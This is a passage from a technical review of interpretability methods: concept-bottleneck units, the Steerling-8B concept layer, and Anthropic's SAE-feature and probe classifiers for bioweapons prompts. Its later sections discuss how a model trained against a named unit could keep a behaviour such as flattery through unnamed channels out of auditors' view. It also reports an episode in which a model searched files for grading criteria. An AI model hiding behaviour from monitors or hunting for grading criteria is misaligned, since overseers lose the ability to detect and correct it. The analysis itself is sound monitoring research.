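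This shows that the training allows a second copy of the topic in the unnamed layer, but real CB-LLMs may not contain one. If the layer held a complete copy, setting the "sports" unit to 100 should often fail to steer the text. On AGNews, the interventions succeed 85% of the time, which is evidence against a complete copy. But 100 is a high setting, and the result applies to ordinary text only to the extent that such text brings the units near that value. A weaker copy could affect the output at normal activations and still be overridden at 100. Researchers could test for a copy by training a small nonlinear classifier on the unnamed layer of the finished model and checking whether it recovers the concept.

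Even a perfect adversary would remove only the concepts on the list. Suppose the AGNews model writes: "The Detroit Lions beat the Chicago Bears 20–16 on Sunday." The named units can show that the model was writing sports news, which any reader can see. They cannot show why it chose Detroit, why 20–16, or whether it was repeating a report or making one up, because four topic units have no way to express such things. The information for those choices went through the unnamed layer, as the design intends. Steerability doesn't capture this, since it measures whether the named units can control the topic and not what share of each word's score they supply. (Steerling-8B, a language model pretrained with a concept layer, faces the same problem of keeping named and unnamed parts separate, with a far longer list of names.)

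Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot that puts named units to more practical use, detecting harmful queries and steering replies. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on two collections of toxic and ordinary conversations, with two units for detection (harmless query and harmful query) and two for steering (harmless reply and toxic reply). Detection accuracy on the test set was 0.9996, and the replies followed the steering units in 91.4% of cases. In the paper's example, the harmful-query unit responds as words such as "kill" and "people" appear.

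The score of 0.9996 is so high that it may partly reflect the make-up of the data. If most of the harmful queries came from one collection and most of the harmless ones from the other, a detector could do well by recognising each collection's style, and a test set drawn from the same two sources would not reveal this. About one steered reply in twelve did not match the chosen setting, which is a high failure rate for a safety device. A user with access to the units can also steer the model toward a toxic reply as easily as a harmless one.

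The label "harmful query" restates the chatbot's verdict without explaining it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same conversations would give the same answer, and neither would show a moderator whether the objection was to violence, drugs or a misunderstood joke. Unlike the classifier, the chatbot lets an operator change the kind of reply without retraining the model. The reasons for the verdict and the wording of the reply still come from parts of the network that have no named concepts.

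## Steerling-8B: a language model pretrained with a concept layer

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from scratch with the concept layer in place, so that the rest of the network could adapt to the named concepts during training. CB-LLM, by contrast, adds a few named units to a language model that is already pretrained. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and published a technical report in August.

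Guide Labs claims in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts that a person can understand and to its training data. The training-data trace is a similarity search that finds training texts resembling the output. Madsen and colleagues, who wrote the technical report, don't claim that those texts caused the output. Their claim about concepts is stronger. They say that each token's score breaks down exactly into concept contributions.

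Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it is trained to predict masked tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block as all masks and filling in its most confident predictions first. The concept layer doesn't depend on this design, and the company has also tested the layer on ordinary left-to-right models.

### Where 33,732 names come from

A language model that processes web pages, proofs and program code needs more than the few hundred concept names from a chatbot that may be enough for restaurant reviews. Guide Labs therefore built Atlas, a system that derives concepts from the training text.

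The team first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). An open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, then gave each chunk ten to fifteen tags for attributes such as topic, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about a Pokémon game got the tags "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical", among others. The process produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

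Next, the team sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" could end up together. They discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral had rated as incoherent, had it write a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others, and merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remained. Fixed lists of tones, demographic references and alignment-related categories bring the total to 33,732. (The alignment list has only eight entries.)

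Finally, the team trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to assign these concepts to new text, and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Steerling-8B learned its concepts from these labels.

Mistral also judged the labels, rating from 1 to 5 how clearly a concept was present in a text. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new text 2.94. A 3 means "moderately present", and a 2 covers a tangential link or a surface-level mention. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success because they wanted to miss as few concepts as possible. On small samples, human raters scored about 0.4 points higher than Mistral. Even so, Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, the lowest-rated of the three sets, and many of them probably mark a concept that the text barely touches on. A unit trained on such labels may respond both to its concept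 and to whatever usually accompanies it.

### Splitting the last hidden state

Just before its output step, the model holds a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each token position. An ordinary language model multiplies h by one row of weights per vocabulary token to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, is a sum over the named concepts, each with a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 further units. These are learned without labels, so they can only be named afterwards, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever remains. In the finished model, the sums include only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

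If W_y is the row of output weights for token y, that token's score is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and a single known concept contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). To explain a passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions over the passage's tokens and ranks the concepts by the totals.

All of this applies only to the last step of the network. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

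### Why the parts always add up

In a toy model, h = (3, 1) and the vocabulary has two tokens. Token A has output weights (1, 1) and token B has (1, −1). The left half of the table splits h sensibly. The right half replaces the known part with an arbitrary vector, (−1, 4).

| Part | Sensible split | Score A | Score B | Arbitrary split | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (−1, 4) | 3 | −5 |
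| Unknown | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | (3.5, −3.5) | 0 | 7 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |

The arbitrary vector is unrelated to h, but the scores are still 4 and 2 because the residual makes up the difference. The match is exact because of how the residual is defined, and it would still be exact if someone filled the known concepts with random vectors or shuffled their names.

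The company's own measure doesn't reliably expose the problem. Its "concept contribution" score is the share of the absolute contributions that comes from concepts, known and unknown together:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The arbitrary split raises this score from 0.75 to 1 for token A but lowers it from 1 to 0.42 for token B, so an average over many tokens is less likely to be misleading than a single example.

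The three parts add up to h, so the concept layer leaves the output unchanged unless someone intervenes. Suppose an auditor sets the "sports" concept to zero. If the auditor holds the residual fixed, the token's score changes by exactly the stated contribution. If the software instead recalculates the residual after the edit, the residual cancels the change and the output stays the same. The stated and actual effects therefore match only if the residual, which nobody can read, is held fixed.

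A model without a residual would not have this problem, and the company started from such a design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a layer that passes only the known and unknown parts to the output step. In that design, the arbitrary split in the table would have changed the scores. The released version keeps the residual. The documentation for Guide Labs' *Steerling* software gives the path to the output as known features plus unknown features plus "epsilon", which it calls a small correction term.

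In their pretraining ablations, Madsen and colleagues found that dropping the residual reduced capability so much that they kept it. Guide Labs reports in the release announcement that removing it from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible, since those benchmarks may not need what the residual carries. Picking the right answer from four is less demanding than writing a paragraph. But the residual is still a side channel, because the designers found that the model needed this correction term.

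### What the training rules out

An arbitrary split is possible on paper, but would training ever produce one? The team optimised four losses together:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

- L_LM is the error in restoring masked tokens.
- L_concept is the mismatch between the known activations and the Atlas labels.
- L_rec trains the unknown part to match whatever remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. If it succeeds and the known activations match the labels, the residual is zero.
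- L_indep penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't encode the same thing twice.

Two further techniques affect the split. The first, residual dropout, randomly blanks out the residual during training, so that the model has to predict from its concepts. The dropout rate was 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in a second, shorter run called mid-training. In the toy example, removing the residual from the sensible split leaves the tokens with scores of 3 and 2, close to the full scores of 4 and 2. Removing it from the arbitrary split leaves 4 and −5, which would make the model far too confident in token A. Over many texts, such errors would raise the loss, and training would correct them.

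Teacher forcing sometimes replaces the model's own concept activations with the Atlas labels. This keeps the language-modelling loss from causing concept leakage in the known activations. The team used the labels every time at first, reduced this to half the time during pretraining, and stopped in mid-training, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. After that, the concept loss still ties each activation to its named concept, but the activation can also carry other information that helps predict the next words.

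The labels themselves are loose. Each applies to a whole chunk, so the concept loss first combines the activations of a concept over the chunk's masked tokens:

k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

A unit can satisfy a chunk's label by activating strongly on any one token or faintly on every token. For example, an activation of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens gives the chunk a probability of 78%. The loss also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so when Atlas misses a concept, training lowers the correct unit's activation.

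These pressures make the table's arbitrary split unlikely, but they do much less to ensure that the named concepts affect the output. If training shrank every known vector Kᵢ to zero, the activations could still match the labels perfectly. The unknown part could account for all of h, which would satisfy the reconstruction loss, and it could not correlate with a known part that is always zero. The model would write good text and its concept contribution would be 1, but no named concept would have any effect.

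A limit on capacity makes this harder. To save memory, the team confined the vectors of the unknown concepts to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the unknown part can't rebuild h alone. The known vectors have no such limit, and training encourages the model to use them whenever dropout removes the residual. A complete collapse is therefore unlikely, but the losses don't determine how much the named concepts contribute, so that has to be measured.

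### How much of a prediction has a name

In the release announcement, Guide Labs reports that over 84% of token-level contribution comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 87.6% for the final base model and 89.3% for the version they later trained to follow instructions. All three figures count known and unknown concepts together.

Coverage by named concepts could therefore be anywhere between almost nothing and 88%. The unknown units outnumber the known ones three to one, and four times as many of them can be active at once, but that doesn't determine how much each group contributes. Coverage is the most important missing number for a model whose selling point is a named layer, and anyone with the released weights could measure it by averaging the known term separately over a sample of text.

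Parts that cancel out can also inflate the concept contribution. Suppose the known part adds 10 to a token's score, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 1. The total is 1 and would still be 1 without the two concept parts, yet the concept contribution is 20 out of 21, or 95%. The independence loss discourages such cancellation but doesn't prevent it. The concept contribution also counts anything that raises all tokens' scores equally, which doesn't affect the model's choice because only differences between scores matter.

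### Whether the names fit

A named concept has to respond to the right texts and push the output towards the right words. Guide Labs measured the two separately.

The concept loss at 8 billion parameters is 0.002, close to the ideal of zero, but a model that can't detect concepts could score about the same. The loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. In the annotator's held-out test, a chunk had about eight labels. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0023.

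The release announcement gives better evidence, with Guide Labs reporting an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts on held-out text. The detectors clearly work, but this AUC still allows many false alarms for rare concepts. With about eight labels per chunk, the average concept appears in roughly one chunk out of 4,000. At this AUC, about 150 of the other 3,999 chunks would score higher than the one that contains the concept. The test also treats the annotator's labels as correct, so a unit that has learned the annotator's mistakes scores better for repeating them.

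For the second point, the team took the words that each concept's vector promotes most and had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's name and description. The final base model averaged 3.77, where 3 means that some words are relevant but many are off-topic, and 4 means that the words are mostly relevant with minor noise. This is a decent result, and it is evidence that the known vectors have not shrunk to nothing and do not point in random directions. However, the test measures only direction, so a short vector can still score well. Mistral also wrote the names, so the naming and rating steps may share weaknesses.

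Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people, using lists of the words that are unusually common in texts labelled with each concept. Nine people first saw the lists for 100 concepts and proposed names for the concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated several candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from.

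| Origin of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People who saw the word list | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject taxonomy | 2.08 |

Raters clearly preferred the Atlas names to the wrong ones, so the names fit their clusters rather than merely sounding plausible. The Atlas names also beat the human names, but this is less impressive because the people had only a list of words, whereas Mistral was given 50 to 100 tags from the cluster.

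More importantly, the study did not use any part of Steerling-8B. It shows that the names suit the labelled texts, but not whether a unit in the model, such as unit 20,000, responds to what its name describes.

### Changing a concept

Steering tests whether the concept vectors can affect the model's output. The team added a concept's vector to the model's hidden states while the model generated 128 tokens. A language-model judge scored how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either is low.

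| Method (72 random concepts) | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The vectors clearly have an effect. They bring out the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text suffers, and on the combined score steering only draws level with simply asking. (The prompting result comes from the model before mid-training.)

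In the first attempt, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, had units that stayed close to zero however strongly the team injected the concept's own vector. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered an injected vector during pretraining. Their own definition of causal faithfulness requires tests to use states that training has covered, and this test did not meet that requirement.

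They repaired it by adding four short steering phases to mid-training, with two extra losses. One trains a concept's unit to activate wherever someone injects its vector, and the other trains the output to favour words typical of the concept. This makes steering more dependable, but successful steering is now weaker evidence that the same units drive the model's ordinary writing, because the model has been trained to respond to injected concepts. The second loss also comes close to training for the word-matching test above, although the score on that test barely rose, from 3.73 to 3.77.

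For safety, Guide Labs envisions that a user who gets a harmful output will look up the concepts that contributed most to it, suppress an objectionable one and generate the text again. Ismail and colleagues show a few examples in which such an intervention removed an unwanted concept. In the release announcement, the company presents concept control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. A few chosen examples can't support that claim. Guide Labs would need to measure how often the intervention works across many harmful requests and check what else it stops the model from saying.

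The way suppression works also limits what it can prove. Besides pushing the hidden states away from the concept, the software lowers the score of every token that the concept's vector promotes:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s·max(0, a_v)

Here a_v is how strongly the vector favours token v, and s sets the strength of the subtraction. Without the cutoff at zero, subtraction would raise the tokens that the vector disfavours. For a concept about publishing, it promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The subtraction applies even if the concept's unit was inactive, so it acts much like a weighted list of discouraged words. If a harmful answer disappears, it may be because the model lost the vocabulary for it. Removing the answer is useful for an operator, but it isn't evidence that the concept caused the answer, and a model could still express the same content in other words.

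### Capability and scale

The base model averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind in relative terms. It beats LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) and is furthest behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap is wider for the instruction-following version, which most people would use. It averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% below the average of its five peers, and beats only LLaMA2 7B.

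These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself hurts performance, because the models also differ in data and compute. To measure that, the team trained small models with and without the layer and fitted curves to the results. They conclude that the layer increases loss by a small amount that stays constant with scale. The largest of these runs with a concept layer used about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with 7.6 × 10²² for Steerling-8B, so the conclusion involves extrapolating by a factor of about 250. The fit predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, reasonably close to the actual 2.72, but there is no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer to compare it with.

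Madsen and colleagues make a bolder claim about interpretability itself, which is that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four of their measures did improve with compute in the small runs. The curves fit loosely, though. Compute explains between 49% and 75% of the variation between models (R² of 0.49 to 0.75), and several curves level off only at the best possible value, which means that the data don't show where the improvement stops. A second set of curves, which uses model size and the number of training tokens separately, fits better, with an R² of 0.62 to 0.94. The two sets make different predictions for Steerling-8B:

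| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between words and names (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The technical report's summary describes the independence loss as better than predicted. That is true of the looser fit, but the loss is about two and a half times what the tighter fit predicts. It also rose late in pretraining, and instruction training then nearly doubled it, from 1.55 to 2.86. Some of the improvement with scale may come from an unfair baseline, since the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers raise this problem for the loss curves, and it could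 also affect the interpretability curves.

The independence loss is also limited because it detects only linear correlation. It would miss information that depends on whether two activations have the same sign, as in the example of the CB-LLM adversary. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output step is linear. The measure therefore shows whether the known and unknown parts overlap in the scores, but it can't show that the unknown part is free of the listed concepts.

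All of these measurements come from Guide Labs. Outside researchers can check some of them, because the weights are public and the company says the model runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They could measure the known share, remove the residual or test individual units against new texts. The scaling results are harder to reproduce because the release doesn't include the training code.

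### Training on the activations that people read

A forum post with the same title as the release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. Its author, who admits to being bearish and asks specialists for their opinion, points out that the company trains the model's activations to agree with labelled concepts. He or she calls this an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training may make the signals look better without changing the behaviour behind them. Steerling-8B could then look interpretable even if the concepts in its explanations had no causal effect on its decisions.

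The concept loss alone isn't enough to settle this, because it rewards a unit for matching its label whether or not the output uses the unit. The imagined model with vanished concept vectors is an extreme version of what the post describes. The other results show that Steerling-8B isn't that model, since its known vectors mostly promote fitting words and injecting them changes the text. But the vectors' effect at full strength doesn't show how much they matter in an ordinary sentence, so the combined figure of 0.876 is a very unsatisfying answer.

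The nickname also suggests a model that learns to hide, a worry that best fits training that penalises a signal. If developers penalise a model whenever a "deception" detector activates, the model may learn to deceive in a way that the detector misses. Steerling-8B's concept loss instead rewards correct labels, including unflattering ones, so the model has no incentive to suppress them.

However, the labels describe texts, not the model's intentions. A unit named "deception" would learn to respond to a chapter about a con artist, but nothing in the training would teach it to respond when the model misleads a user about a refund, because that text would be about refunds.

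The objection will matter more if the company carries out its plans. Madsen and colleagues propose that later training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision as well as for what it writes. If developers penalised a "flattery" unit in this way, the model could stop flattering, or it could keep flattering through the unknown concepts and the residual, which aren't penalised. The unit's activation would fall in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the named concepts couldn't tell which had happened.

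## Anthropic's bioweapons-prompt classifier built on SAE features

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, trained a classifier to recognise prompts about biological weapons. Its inputs were features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had already found, whereas CB-LLM and Steerling-8B start with a list of names and train units to fit it. The study was probably the first detailed trial of a safety classifier with SAE features as inputs.

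The researchers asked readers to treat the results like early experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The models are also long out of date, so the scores now matter less than two other findings. The researchers could identify a flaw in their training data by inspecting the classifier, and the part of the activations that no feature explains detected harmful prompts about as well as the features did.

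### The set-up

The classifier had to tell harmful prompts about biology from harmless ones. Bricken and colleagues trained it on synthetic prompts and tested it on five synthetic sets and one human-written set. One synthetic set was a copy of another with its prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

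The researchers used a small research model with 18 layers and a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had one million features. They took activations from the middle layer of each model and trained the autoencoders on extra biology text, some of it synthetic, to get more precise biology features.

The head was a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. Training added a penalty on the weights, and the two kinds of classifier had different ones:

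features (L1): error + λ Σ|wⱼ|

raw activations (L2): error + λ Σwⱼ²

The L1 penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so a feature that helps only a little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The L2 penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, so most weights end up small but not zero. With a million features, L1 may leave few enough nonzero weights for a person to read through. The choice of penalty doesn't seem to affect accuracy much. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used the same two penalties and found no difference in performance when varying them. A zero weight doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is uninformative, though. If two features always activate together, L1 may keep one and drop the other, even though both carry the same information.

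The classifier also needs one number per feature for the whole prompt, while the autoencoder produces one per token. Bricken and colleagues tried two solutions. The first uses only the last token, when the model has processed the entire prompt. The second, maximum pooling, takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt:

pooledⱼ = max over all tokens t of cₜⱼ

In a prompt such as "My father has tuberculosis. Can he still use his asthma inhaler?", a pathogen feature might reach 2.4 at "tuberculosis" and fall to 0.3 by the question mark. Maximum pooling keeps the 2.4, while the last-token approach uses the 0.3. But maximum pooling would also record a feature for sprays at "inhaler", without indicating that the two activations came from different sentences about a sick parent. Maximum pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which means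 more evidence but also more chances of relying on irrelevant features.

### Where the features helped

With maximum pooling, the feature classifiers outperformed those using raw activations on every synthetic set, though Bricken and colleagues describe the result on the 18-layer model more cautiously, as similar or perhaps slightly stronger. The advantage disappeared on the human-written prompts, where last-token activations did better than maximum pooling. On Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed features on these prompts.

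The largest reported gain was on the translated and re-encoded prompts, where the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. The feature classifier therefore misranked 4% of harmful-harmless pairs, compared with 10% for the raw-activation classifier. In one of the researchers' examples, a biology student asks about complications after pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier labelled the question differently when it was written in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier correctly labelled both versions harmless. The researchers take these results as evidence that features may generalise better to unfamiliar formats.

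That may be right, but the comparison has a weakness. The researchers also took the maximum of each entry separately for the raw-activation classifier. A high maximum for a feature means that its pattern appeared somewhere in the prompt, but the maximum of a raw activation entry has no particular meaning, and the pooled vector combines entries from different tokens in a way that may never have occurred in the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) criticises this baseline and reports that pooling raw activations this way works poorly. In Bricken and colleagues' tests, it still beat using the last token on the synthetic sets, but a better baseline might have closed the gap.

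The results on the human-written set are more worrying. Adding synthetic biology data to the autoencoder's training improved results on every set except this one, and maximum pooling helped on the synthetic sets but hurt here. The failure of both changes on the only prompts written by people suggests that the classifier may be partly learning what synthetic prompts look like. Bricken and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason for the pooling result, and they had a way to check for it.

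### The academic-formatting cue

Anthropic's researchers listed the features with the largest weights and read the training prompts that activated each one. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed the verdict towards "harmless", had no obvious connection to biology or weapons. It responded to text that specifies the formatting of an academic publication.

The classifier had a good statistical reason to use it. In three of the synthetic sets the feature was active in 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. Here is an invented set of 1,000 prompts with that pattern:

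| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies academic formatting | 120 | 10 |
| Does not | 380 | 490 |

A prompt with the cue has an 8% chance of being harmful, compared with 56% for a prompt without it. A logistic regression with no other input would give the cue a weight of about −2.7, which is larger in magnitude than the pathogen feature's contribution in the example at the start of this report. The correlation is real within the data, but it's a bad reason to consider a request safe, because anyone can ask for a formatted answer to any question.

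Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero for every prompt and retrained the classifier. Scores fell on three of the five synthetic sets, but the effect on the human-written prompts was neutral. These results fit the explanation that the correlation between academic formatting and harmlessness came from how the synthetic prompts were generated, in which case removing the feature should lower scores only on sets with the same pattern. If the formatting were a real sign of harmless intent, scores should also have fallen on the human-written prompts, provided that they contained it often enough.

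The neutral result would also appear if people rarely mentioned formatting in their prompts. Even then, the synthetic test scores were inflated, because the formatting cue raised them but couldn't help on prompts from people. The retrained classifier could also have replaced the missing feature with others that respond to the same text, so the drop in scores may understate how much the original classifier relied on formatting.

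The cue also predicted where both the classifier trained on features and the one trained on raw activations would fail, so the flaw came from the data, not from using features as inputs.

This is roughly what a named layer is supposed to achieve. The feature's name fit, and its weight showed how the classifier used it, so a person could notice a shortcut that the accuracy figures did not reveal. Using SAE features did not stop the classifier from learning the shortcut, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) likewise finds that these features are susceptible to dataset shortcuts in classifiers for malicious prompts. Bricken and colleagues considered the features particularly well suited to helping people notice such flaws, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* later found that ordinary baselines can expose the same kind of flaw.

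### A decision tree with three questions

Even a short list of weighted features takes some effort to follow, because a decision can depend on dozens of small contributions. The researchers therefore also trained decision trees, which replace the weighted sum with a series of questions. A tree of depth two has one question at the top and a different one in each of its two branches, so every prompt is sorted into one of four groups by two questions.

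The three features in their depth-two tree detect:

- mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens
- questions about turning something into an aerosol
- questions about keeping a pathogen viable

The thresholds are all close to zero, so each question effectively tests whether a feature is active at all. A moderator could explain any verdict in a sentence and could also easily see how the tree might fail. For example, a hospital technician who asks how to keep a tuberculosis sample alive until it reaches the laboratory could activate both the first and third features for a legitimate reason, and the tree has no third question to identify that reason.

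The trees are easier to understand than logistic regression, but they performed worse. The best depth on the validation data was five, which allows up to 31 questions and 32 groups, so a tree small enough to take in at a glance is a simplified version of one that already performed worse than logistic regression. Bricken and colleagues recommend such trees where ease of understanding matters more than performance, and later monitors take the idea further with explicit Boolean rules over features.

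Trees built on features did beat trees built on raw activations. A tree splits on one input at a time, and a pattern such as "mentions a pathogen" is spread over many entries of the activation vector, so no single entry shows it clearly. A feature represents the pattern as a single number. This is decent evidence that individual features are more useful units than individual entries, whether or not the features' names are exactly right.

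### The part that no feature explains

The residual, r, is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild of the activation vector x. For the last token, a little algebra shows how a raw-activation probe relates to the features (leaving out constants):

x = Σ cⱼfⱼ + r

w·x = Σ cⱼ(w·fⱼ) + w·r

The score of any raw-activation probe is thus the score of a feature classifier with weights w·fⱼ, plus a residual term. If the features contain all the information relevant to the task, a classifier can drop the residual term without loss.

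On Claude 3 Sonnet with the last-token approach, the features alone did worse than the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the residual and added its output probability to the feature classifier's inputs. This closed the gap but also created a side channel, since the extra input has no name beyond "residual".

Anthropic's researchers also tested a classifier that received only the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It performed about as well as the classifiers that received the features or the raw activations. If the autoencoder had moved the relevant information into the features, the residual classifier should have done little better than guessing.

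Their hypothesis is shrinkage. An autoencoder's training loss penalises large activations, so it sets each activation slightly too low, and a faint trace of the feature stays behind. The effect is easy to calculate for a vector that contains a single feature with strength a, so that x = a·f, where f has length 1. The autoencoder chooses the activation c that minimises

(a − c)² + αc

which gives c = a − α/2 as long as that is positive. With a = 2 and α = 0.4, the activation is 1.8 and the residual is 0.2·f. For a text without the feature, the residual is zero. A probe on the residual can tell the two texts apart just as well as a probe on the original vector, because it can make up for a signal that is ten times weaker with a weight that is ten times larger. The trace only has to stand out from whatever else is in the residual.

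Shrinkage is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, and at least two other things could also explain the score. The dictionary may lack some relevant features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the residual into a part that a linear function of the original vector can predict and a part that it can't, and suggests that the second contains fewer features still to be learned. The first could therefore contain relevant features that the dictionary hasn't learned. Alternatively, the task may be so easy that almost any part of the vector is enough, especially when cues such as academic formatting are available.

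One could separate these explanations by repeating the test with a newer autoencoder that has no penalty on the size of its activations. The residual's score should drop sharply if shrinkage is responsible, but if it stays high, the residual must contain the information for another reason.

If the residual comes from shrinkage, it is a faint copy of the features, and their names cover what it contains. If it comes from gaps in the dictionary, it holds relevant information that nobody has named. In either case, the classifier's good score shows only that the features hold enough information for this task, not that they hold all the relevant information or that none of it is duplicated elsewhere. An engineer who deletes the pathogen features from a running language model and adds the residual back could therefore leave a usable trace of the same information in the model.

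### What Anthropic has used since

Anthropic's researchers went back to raw activations to filter bioweapons prompts. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model and needed almost no extra computation, but the researchers had not yet tested them against attackers who adapt to them.

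One of these probes also avoids the pooling problem. It scores each token separately, smooths the scores along the text and takes the maximum of the smoothed scores:

EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, between 0 and 1. If a single token scores 1 among zeros, the maximum is only 0.5, while three in a row bring it to 0.88. The maximum now applies to a score with a clear meaning instead of thousands of unnamed entries. After reviewing the earlier feature classifier and later tests by others, the researchers write that linear probing is hard to beat and that sparse autoencoders can help debug training data.

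The production system took the same approach. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole system requires about 1% extra computation.

Anthropic has used SAE features for a different purpose, to pick out transcripts for people to read. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using features to monitor transcripts from the model's training, for the first time at that scale. The team chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They recorded each feature's maximum activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the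 most concerning ones.

Even at this threshold, false alarms add up across features. With 50 independent features, for example, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one above its limit. Many alarms are also irrelevant, because a deception feature can activate when the model only reads about deception or writes a story with a liar in it. The team removed groups of such alarms before the review. The remaining alarms included one from an episode in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found.

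Anthropic also says it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal, which is the practice that critics of Steerling-8B worry about. However, people monitoring the features sometimes found training problems that Anthropic then fixed, so the features had some indirect influence on training.

The number of feature activations to read is still a problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, and that many features are "boring" ones about syntax or particular words. The researchers averaged the activation vectors over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. A language-model judge preferred the resulting features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, when the judge used these features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the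 time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, so the averaging loses detail.

By July 2026, Anthropic was also using a natural language autoencoder for this kind of review. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an investigation with this tool, which turns the activations at each token into a short written description, so investigators read sentences instead of feature names and numbers. However, Anthropic had warned in the Mythos Preview system card that an earlier tool of this type may invent details that aren't in the activations.

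## Feature classifiers against ordinary probes: 113 datasets and a harmful-intent test

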